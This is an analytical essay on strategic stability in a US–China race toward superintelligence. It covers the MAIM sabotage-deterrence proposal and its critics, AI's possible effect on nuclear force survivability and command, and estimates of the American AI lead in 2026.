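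### Riding out the transition to AGI

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produce them. The strategy aims to ensure that the United States can avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

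This would help crisis stability because resilience makes being struck first less harmful, which raises R, and good countermeasures make coming second less frightening, which raises W. A government that expects to cope with a Chinese lead has less reason to prevent one by attacking.

The strategy does less to ease China's fears. If Chinese leaders expect an American lead to ruin them, better protection for the American programme will not change that, and they may decide to act before the protection is finished. It is also difficult to design countermeasures against weapons that do not exist yet, and some countermeasures could be useful in an attack.

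Spare capacity also creates a problem for arms-race stability. A backup data centre looks just like an additional one, and in peacetime its owner will want to use it. China could reasonably see it as more American computing power and build more of its own. Thicker walls, buried cooling equipment and stored copies of finished models don't create this problem, because nobody can train a new model with them. However, each stored copy gives spies another chance to steal the model.

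## The proposal to deter AI races by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes that the United States and China each threaten to sabotage any AI project that might give the other lasting dominance, and deliberately leave their own data centres open to the same treatment. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is probably the most widely discussed plan for avoiding war on the way to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the AI company Scale AI when the paper was published.

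### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the only country with superintelligence might invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to disarm its rival's nuclear forces. If that country lost control of the system, its rival would still be in danger. They conclude that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence without trying to stop it.

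They also think a great power could stop it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published that September, points out that the most advanced AI projects need data centres so large and hot that they are hard to bury. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block their supply of chips for months or years.

Under the proposal, a government would escalate in steps. It would begin by spying on the rival's project, then secretly sabotage its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on it. If that failed, the government could bomb data centres and eventually threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival a chance to back down.

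The paper argues that the threat described by this ladder exists whether or not anyone announces it, because AI projects are already vulnerable. It also recommends that governments make the arrangement more stable by discussing which projects they would attack, building data centres away from cities, and accepting inspections. A person can believe that China might sabotage an American project without wanting the United States to make sabotage easier. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that the paper blurs the description with the recommendation.

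### Why it works differently from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the sequence of events is different. Under MAD, each country can own nuclear missiles without provoking an attack, and its rival's second-strike capability deters it from firing them. Neither country has to act until the other attacks.

Under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival has a working superintelligence, because afterwards it may have no effective response. The arrangement therefore depends on each side being able to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call such an attack preemption, although an attack on a threat that is still months away is usually called preventive.

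*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a formula that helps to show what is missing from a race to AGI. Let V be the gain from a successful nuclear first strike, π the chance of success, and D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. Leaving out a fixed cost that the paper also includes, attacking pays only when

V > (1 − π)D / π

If D is 100, the gain has to exceed 100 when the chance of success is one in two, and 1,900 when it is one in twenty. A secure second-strike capability lowers the chance of success, which makes waiting safe. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the loser has no second strike, so waiting is dangerous. MAIM is meant to supply the missing penalty by letting the losing side strike before the race ends.

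Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to retaliate, and they would almost certainly reach their targets. Nuclear weapons also stay under their owners' control, and both sides understand all of this. In their view, MAIM lacks a clear red line, good visibility, reliable attribution and shared understanding, and the other three conditions are doubtful.

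Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these standards apply to retaliation. A government can sabotage a dangerous project without first surviving an attack, and fear of sabotage can discourage a developer even if nobody knows who would carry it out. This answers the objection about surviving weapons, but the objection about attribution is harder to dismiss. Governments would use the ladder to warn a rival to stop, and a rival that finds an unexplained fault in its cooling system may not realise that the fault is a warning.

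### Watching a rival's laboratories

The threat also requires each government to know how advanced the other's AI is. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that this will be very difficult. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheaply trained R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers said they were surprised. Agencies would have to watch a dozen or more laboratories, some spread over many sites, and a breakthrough could be complete before analysts understand it. Even successful spying could raise tensions, because the rival may struggle to tell whether a spy is measuring its progress or stealing its methods.

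Arnold describes two possible mistakes. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it is too late. A government that considers the second mistake fatal will tolerate many attacks based on false alarms. This is Schelling's problem of the over-sensitive warning system, but a bid for superintelligence is harder to recognize than a bomber on radar.

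Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push governments towards inspections they would otherwise refuse. But David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this is circular. A government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, and it needs a believable threat to get the inspections. It could instead get them by threatening something unrelated to AI, but that would amount to blackmail.

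The reply is a fair defence of MAIM's description of the world, but it gives less support to the recommendation, because a government that announces it will attack on evidence of its rival's progress gives that rival a new reason to hide the evidence.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja favour drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design the next generation of AI with no human involvement. They distinguish this from research in which AI only helps people, but AI-assisted research can gradually become an intelligence recursion. If people do half of a company's research this year, a tenth next year and a hundredth the year after, a Chinese official would struggle to say when the company crossed the line.

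Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages of AI speeding up its own development are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. The MIRI essay adds that a model trained to write software will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developers wanted that. Developers can also improve a model after training in ways they did not foresee. If they cannot predict what their own model will be able to do, foreign spies are unlikely to know.

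Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have hinted that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also work with vague words such as "reasonable". Governments could start with a rough threshold and refine it in talks. If talks fail, the first acts of sabotage would show the rival that it has gone too far.

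The power grid is a weak comparison because everyone notices a blackout, so the only uncertainty is how the victim will respond. But the two sides may disagree about whether an intelligence recursion has happened. And if a state has to communicate its red line through sabotage, its rival learns where the line was only after an attack.

The MIRI essay would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see these activities more easily and would have more time to act. But this line would rule out much useful AI along with the dangerous kind, and neither country has an obvious reason to accept that while it still hopes to gain from AI.

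Whether sabotage could come in time depends heavily on how fast a recursion would run. Abecassis thinks it might outpace any response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years, which would leave time for sabotage, though a government would need some of that time to work out what it was seeing.

### How much time sabotage buys

Sabotage may only delay a project, since developers can restore a saved copy of the model. According to the MIRI essay, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects and both continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a scenario in which even physical attacks stopped AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

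Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a related objection in 2025. A country loses its project whether it abandons it or continues and suffers sabotage, so it may as well continue.

Sabotage would have to be very likely to succeed to deter a country that values superintelligence highly. As an illustration, suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a country and trying to build it costs 10. If sabotage stops the project with probability q, the expected value of trying is 100(1 − q) − 10, so the country gives up only if q is above 90 per cent. If superintelligence is worth 1,000, q has to be above 99 per cent. Suppose the saboteur also inflicts a punishment worth 100 whenever it stops the project. If superintelligence is worth 100, q then only has to be above 45 per cent. Punishment makes the threat much stronger, but it requires attacking things other than the AI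 project, and such attacks are more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond by setting a more modest goal for MAIM. They write that even without preventing superintelligence, it would be useful if it delayed destabilising projects for some years while governments built a system with better verification. A determined country would still have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. The threat of sabotage might also steer it away from the riskiest methods, especially recursion.

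Delay can matter when a lead is short. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in April 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States, so sabotage that delayed the United States by six months would have closed the gap. But if American sabotage had also delayed China by six months, the gap would have stayed the same and both countries would have had reason to distrust each other more.

### From sabotage to war

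A threat of sabotage is credible only if the government making it is willing to face the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war. The RAND critics doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They fear that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

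Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either government going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect opinion to shift as officials understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that governments will be tempted to attack in any case, so an agreed escalation ladder is better than improvised violence.

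The ladder helps only while its lower steps work. A failed cyberattack alerts the victim, which then improves its security, and the attacker must then give up or do something more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper that shares two authors with *Triple Risk*, had raised this problem. It said deterrence might slow both countries, but warned that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable.

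### Would the United States back down?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated how likely MAIM is to describe what will happen. For the case in which the United States leads, he put the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone reached superintelligence at 70 per cent. He gave a 60 per cent chance that China, believing this, would take effective action, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM describes the outcome in this case.

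These probabilities are Delaney's personal guesses, and the result depends on what counts as success. He calls Chinese action effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. The first two steps are enough for that, and their probabilities multiply to 42 per cent. The 25 per cent figure fits the stronger outcome in which Washington also gives way. Delaney acknowledges that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

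Delaney's estimate is more useful for showing how the policy advice reverses depending on one's view of MAIM. Those who want MAIM to work should favour remote data centres and stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that China can monitor US projects and has less need of missiles. If they would rather the United States raced ahead, they should favour hardened sites, training spread over many places, and a firm promise to retaliate. In either case, Delaney recommends research on verification and AI safety.

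The two governments show little sign of thinking in MAIM's terms. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, observed in early 2026 that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. American public statements have not moved towards mutual restraint since then. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right about China, Delaney's 70 per cent looks too high for the present, though an obvious American breakthrough could change Chinese minds quickly.

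### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. For example, a brilliant AI-designed drug would still need trials, and a new weapon would still need a factory. If so, no country would have a single moment at which it could seize permanent control, and its rivals would have little reason to start a war to prevent that. Mazarr worries more about separate disasters, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen, which bombing a Chinese data centre would not prevent.

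Under Mazarr's strategy, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would avoid using new capabilities in ways that suggest they want to subjugate the other. Washington would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The main element is resilience, which covers protected data centres, much stronger cybersecurity, and infrastructure that can keep working after an attack. The strategy resembles Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy, but adds the promises. Mazarr also wants each side to keep the ability to retaliate against an AI-enabled attack, which would restore the second-strike logic that he thinks MAIM reverses.

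The promises are the weakest part. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models the problem as a game in which a leading state signals that it would not abuse a decisive advantage, and its rival then decides whether to attack before the leader gets that advantage. If the rival holds back, the leader chooses whether to keep its word. A promise that the leader can break without consequence should not reassure the rival much, and Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself in advance. He mentions one possibility, which is to build the AI so that it refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. China would still have to believe that the rule existed and worked.

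Mazarr's plan is better than MAIM for crisis stability if he is right that progress will be gradual, because a government that can absorb a setback has time to find out what its rival is doing. But it does less than MAIM to slow the race. Both countries would keep investing to avoid falling behind, and each would probably decide how much to invest based on what the other was doing.

### What MAIM would do to the race and to a crisis

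MAIM could slow the race. If a country could reliably sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, it would have less need to match the rival's spending, and the reaction coefficients in Richardson's equations would fall. The rival would also gain less from making the bid.

Threatening sabotage deters a rival only if both sides expect the sabotage to work, and if the saboteur can find the rival's projects and will accept the consequences of attacking them. Even then, the threat limits only the last stretch before superintelligence. The two countries could still race up to the red line, and the original paper wants the United States to stay competitive. If either country thinks it can escape sabotage, the competition may spread to hidden data centres, better security and new cyberweapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the cost of protection slows the rival's research, but once the protection is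 in place, it also weakens the threat.

In a crisis, the choice between sabotaging now and waiting depends largely on whether sabotage will still work later. Suppose US leaders think there is an even chance that a Chinese project has crossed the red line, and they will know for certain in a month. Chinese dominance would do the United States 100 units of harm. Sabotage would do 30 whenever it happens, because it might lead to war, and sabotage today has an 80 per cent chance of success. The expected harm from sabotaging now is therefore 40 units, with 30 from the sabotage itself and 10 from the one-in-ten chance that the project has crossed the line and the sabotage fails.

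If sabotage will work just as well in a month, the expected loss from waiting is only 25, because Washington will then attack only if the danger proves real. But if China is moving its chips to hidden sites and the chance of success will fall to 40 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 45. Washington then does better to attack at once, even though half of such attacks would hit a harmless project. Chinese officials can do the same calculation. If they expect an attack, they have reason to hide the chips sooner or strike first, which is the spiral Arnold fears.

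The best argument for leaving data centres exposed is that a government that knows it can still stop a project next month has time to check its facts. But an exposed data centre is easier to attack today, and leaders who believe they can damage one without starting a war may not wait. MAIM would calm a crisis only if sabotage stayed both dependable and risky enough that nobody used it without good evidence.

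## AI and the survival of nuclear forces

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that a country with superintelligence might find a way to disarm its rival's nuclear forces. Strategists regard such a threat as the classic cause of crisis instability. There are good reasons to doubt that AI will ever make a disarming strike reliable. But Chinese leaders can't rule it out, and some ways of protecting their forces would speed up the arms race or make a mistaken launch more likely.

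### What each side has in 2026

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. China stores nearly all of them separately from its missiles, in regional depots and a central site in the Qinling mountains. In a crisis, troops would fit warheads to missiles on heavy trucks, which can hide in tunnels across a vast mountainous area. China is also building about 350 new silos, 320 of them in three fields in the northern deserts. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 already hold missiles, although the researchers found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), China may keep up to 34 warheads with operational units.

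China's six missile submarines are less secure. The first boats of their class were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian ones, so China would probably keep its submarines in defended waters near its coast during a war. Their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea.

*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* estimates that the United States has about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 are deployed. Its submarines are the hardest part of the force to destroy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, the country has 14 of these submarines, with 20 missiles each, and keeps eight to ten on patrol at any time. Another 400 missiles, each with one warhead, are in silos across five states.

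China therefore has more to fear from a surprise attack. Kristensen and colleagues think China's launchers are so widely dispersed that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with some of its missiles. They also expect that rising tension or conventional fighting would precede an attack, giving China time to arm the missiles. But an American officer who sees warheads leaving storage and trucks leaving tunnels cannot easily tell whether China is protecting its forces or preparing to use them.

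### Finding mobile launchers

AI would probably help an attacker most against land-based launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment discussed the problem in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

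Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, analysts need three hours to spot it in an image, and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 140 kilometres of where it was photographed, an area of about 62,000 square kilometres. If software spots it in two minutes, the radius shrinks to 21 kilometres and the area to about 1,400 square kilometres, which is still far more than one warhead can cover. Nearly all of the remaining delay is the missile's flight time, so to shrink the area much further, an attacker would have to fire from closer or redirect the missile on the way.

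The defender also has cheap ways to make the search harder. Crews can move launchers at night or under cloud, hang netting over roads, and build decoys that look and drive like real launchers. In a war, the defender could also attack satellites to open gaps in coverage, although this would be provocative. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz adds that an attacker would have to track every launcher at once, across a very large country, and get each position to a weapon before the launcher moved.

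Better tracking could make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear, even if neither side attempts a disarming strike. China's DF-26 missile, which can reach American bases on Guam, carries either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. China has about 300 launchers and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for it. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would want to destroy the conventional missiles. Software such as Maven would help find them, but it might not show which launchers carried nuclear warheads. Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China might respond to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons. Wu Riqiang's reassurance that enough of those forces would survive a conventional war becomes less convincing as launchers become easier to find.

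### Tracking submarines

Submarines are a much harder target. Radar barely works through seawater, so navies have to listen for them. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea bends and distorts it, while growing ship traffic adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and filtering out the noise. Uncrewed vehicles could patrol continuously, and seabed sensors could monitor the narrow passages that submarines have to use. But small underwater vehicles have little power and cannot easily communicate, so Horowitz thinks that a network that could track every submarine would need advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI. The defender can also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Fearon reports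 a more drastic idea from his colleague Andrew Lim: putting missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Qinghai, where no enemy could hunt them.

Better tracking would threaten China's submarines long before America's, unless China's planned quieter class enters service first. China has fewer submarines, they are louder, and all six normally use one base on Hainan. American, Japanese, Australian and British forces already try to follow them.

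### Attacking the command system

An attacker would not need to find every weapon if it could stop the order to fire from getting through. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider blocking that order perhaps the most plausible use of AI against a nuclear force. Targeting software cannot help an attacker reach a bunker 700 metres underground, but the bunker depends on networks that skilled hackers might penetrate, and AI could help them look for weaknesses.

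The attacker could not test its malware on the real system without risking discovery. Fearon also points out that the damage would probably be temporary, so a physical attack would have to follow before engineers restored the network. A defender can isolate its nuclear networks from the internet more strictly and use printed tables of random codes, which no intruder can read remotely. Complete isolation is impossible, however, because submarines and some mobile launchers need radio or acoustic signals.

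China's tight central control makes this threat more serious, because a broken communications link could leave intact missiles unused. Beijing could reduce that danger by authorising local commanders to fire if they lost contact, but this would make an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

### Missile defence

AI might also help missile defences track many incoming warheads and assign interceptors to them. Fearon thinks that a near-perfect defence would be even harder to build than a disarming strike. An attacker can add decoys or use weapons that change course unpredictably. In 2021 China tested a glide vehicle that travelled around the world, about 40,000 kilometres, and came close to its target. A state that could not get missiles through might send uncrewed submarines towards enemy ports or smuggle in small bombs. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently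 in part because of American missile defences.

An imperfect defence matters more when it follows a first strike. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. Against 100 warheads, 20 would get through on average. If a first strike had left the enemy with only five, the defence would have a 33 per cent chance of stopping them all. Chinese planners can therefore worry about an American defence that would have almost no chance of stopping their whole force.

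### The odds of a perfect strike

Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues, published in September 2025, gives the fullest case against an AI-enabled disarming strike. Such a strike would need thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people to work as planned, with no realistic rehearsal. AI can learn to manage air traffic from experience, but there is no experience of destroying China's nuclear forces for it to learn from. A model could simulate the attack, but a leader would have no good way to tell whether the simulation was accurate.

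The defender can also create uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can remove. If a commander chooses a launcher's next hiding place by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligent computer cannot reliably predict the choice. Edward Geist, whose 2023 book Fearon draws on, thinks combining all the sensor readings could be too hard for any computer, and decoys make the calculation harder.

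Small failure rates add up across many targets. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is about 37 per cent (0.99^100).

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 20 targets | All of 100 targets | All of 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
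| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Multiplying the success rates is valid only if the targets are independent, and real failures would tend to cluster. One flaw in the tracking software might save every launcher of a certain type. For the same average success rate, clustering makes both a perfect strike and a disastrous failure more likely than the table suggests. This makes the lack of testing especially important. A president who believes the rate is 99.9 per cent expects a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100 targets. If the true rate is 95 per cent, the chance is below 1 per cent.

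I find Fearon's argument convincing for a leader who is choosing between an attack and a tolerable peace. It is weaker in a crisis, where the alternative may be absorbing the enemy's attack. In the earlier example, peace was worth 0, striking first −80 and being struck first −100, which gave a threshold of 80 per cent. Suppose a perfect strike is worth −20 and an imperfect one is still worth −80. With a 37 per cent chance of perfection, striking first is worth about −58 on average, and the threshold falls to 58 per cent. A government that thinks war is coming anyway can therefore be tempted to strike first even if the strike is unreliable.

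Fearon accepts much of this. He thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely, but sees more danger from reciprocal fear in an intense crisis or the early days of a war. In the same collection, Miles Brundage shares Mueller's concern that such fear could lead a state to strike first.

Winter-Levy expects dangerous periods if AI improves faster than states can adapt their forces. Rivals would notice a new network of underwater sensors and have time to respond, but they might not notice that the United States had become much better at reading the images it already collected. Washington could gain a real advantage for a while. Beijing could also come to fear an advantage that did not exist, since it would have no way to check.

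### More warheads and faster launches

A government that fears for its missiles can build more of them. In the table, increasing the number of targets from 100 to 300 cuts the attacker's chance of success from 37 per cent to 5 per cent. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it reported in 2025 that production had slowed. Kristensen and colleagues attribute the new silos to probable motives including protection against a first strike, American missile defences and national prestige. They do not list AI, and construction began in 2020, before most of the current alarm about AI. Fear of AI would therefore add to a build-up that has other causes.

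The United States has reason to respond because it has traditionally aimed at enemy nuclear forces, which makes every new silo a possible target, even if it is empty. Aiming two warheads at each of the 350 silos would take 700, or about 40 per cent of those the United States now deploys. American planners need not cover every silo at once, but they could deploy more warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. The US Air Force is now ready to put several warheads on each Minuteman missile if ordered, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Deploying more warheads would give China a stronger reason to worry about its silos. In Richardson's terms, better AI tracking could raise both sides' reaction coefficients.

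China can also plan to launch sooner. The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards what the PLA calls an "early warning counterstrike", a launch after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. The report of the exercise did not specify whether the missiles were nuclear.

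Kristensen and colleagues caution that none of this proves a formal change of policy. China may want to be able to disperse and fire quickly without intending to fire on warning, and it still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Xi's purges of the missile force also make him less likely to leave warheads with its officers in peacetime. The United States and Russia can both launch before their silos are destroyed, and both insist this is stabilising. They have a point, because an attacker gains little from hitting silos that may be empty when its warheads arrive.

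Launching on warning gives leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and did not report an attack to his superiors. A Chinese officer might be less confident that a warning was false if American AI seemed to make a disarming strike possible.

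Fear of losing a small nuclear force links arms-race stability to crisis stability. It leads China to build silos in peacetime, and because silos cannot move, it also gives China a reason to launch the missiles in them quickly in a crisis. Road netting, decoys and quieter submarines would protect China's forces without requiring a faster launch decision, and they would give the United States fewer new targets. But a larger arsenal could also have a calming effect, because Chinese leaders would have less reason to overreact to a warning if they felt sure that enough weapons would survive.

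### AI in nuclear command

Governments keep their nuclear command systems secret, so outsiders know little about how much those systems use AI. Kristensen and Korda report that experts assume AI mainly supports tasks such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring. AI Frontiers notes that an American defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees growing international agreement on keeping humans in the loop, including between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden in November 2024.

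Like Qi, advisers to NTI (2025), an American nuclear security group, worry that human control may not be enough. Early-warning software would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there is no record of real ones, and an enemy might feed it false signals. The software might give an officer in Petrov's position a few more minutes, or the officer might trust it too much to question it.

Horowitz expects the risks that states take with AI to depend mainly on how secure they feel. A government has little reason to automate warning or launch if it is confident its weapons would survive, and more if it fears losing its leaders and communications in the first minutes of an attack. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to allow retaliation after such a loss, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. By most accounts, it looked for signs of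 a nuclear explosion and then checked whether the leadership was still in contact. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to lower-ranking officers. It used no machine learning, and people still took part in the launch.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

A government might also automate its weapons to win a confrontation. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. These bids are hard to believe because carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a computer may be more convincing, because fear of retaliation would not stop the computer from carrying out the threat.

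Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three British survey experiments, reported in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) and an earlier version, *Out of the Loop* (2025). In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Putin kept control of the launch in one version of the scenario, while in the other an AI system would fire automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

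The effects were clearest in the first experiment, with 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than other participants did, and the chance of a nuclear accident 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying Putin (20 per cent against 11 per cent). A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the blunt statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

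In the third experiment, 117 members of the British Parliament answered questions about both versions. Their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases, and their estimates of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimate for the automated system, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

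These results give some support to the worry that automation could help a country in a crisis, but they probably overstate how much. Respondents learned that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to consider whether the claim was a bluff. The experiments also concerned Russia, which has made no public commitment to human control like those of China and the United States. Even if an automated threat succeeded, a false alarm from the threatening country's own sensors could trigger the launch after both governments had decided to stop.

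## How a perceived AI lead affects attack and racing

A government that thinks its rival is pulling ahead in AI can invest more, or it can attack before the gap grows. Either choice depends on how big it thinks the gap is. At the end of 2026, estimates of the American lead over China ranged from two months to two years, depending on the measure.

### Measuring the lead

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index of model capability. American companies built every model that topped the index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

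Later tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, gave similar figures. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 and put it about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model from June matched the overall ability of an American model released six months earlier, but matched the cyberattack and defence skills of one released only four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found gaps of four to five months on narrow cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025.

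The lead looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from 15 per cent early in the year to about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released a new model in September. It also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months. But EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives one of China's best models a score of 46 to 47 on another index, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, which is a gap of about 20 per cent. Percentage gaps depend on how hard the test questions are, so they are a poor guide to how long China would take to catch up.

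The American lead in computing power is much larger. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* research estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site reached the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2026. The world's largest site had about that much in August 2024.

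| What is compared | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models on Epoch AI's index | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4, overall ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall ability | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber ability | June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Zhang's estimate for leading models | October 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Horinger and the world's largest data centre | August 2026 | About 2 years |

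Horinger is only one site, and China can spread its work over many. Still, computing power matters, and a lead measured in months of model quality doesn't account for it. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies.

A government worried about decline will also consider how the gap is likely to change. Horinger should have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, while the record for the largest site has been doubling every seven months. If both trends continue, Horinger's capacity relative to the largest site will fall from 7 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent. Chip production looks a little better for China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory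 will grow from nearly three times to nine. Together, these changes would reduce the gap in total computing power produced from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold, so China would be catching up but still very far behind.

### A lead that vanished in a week

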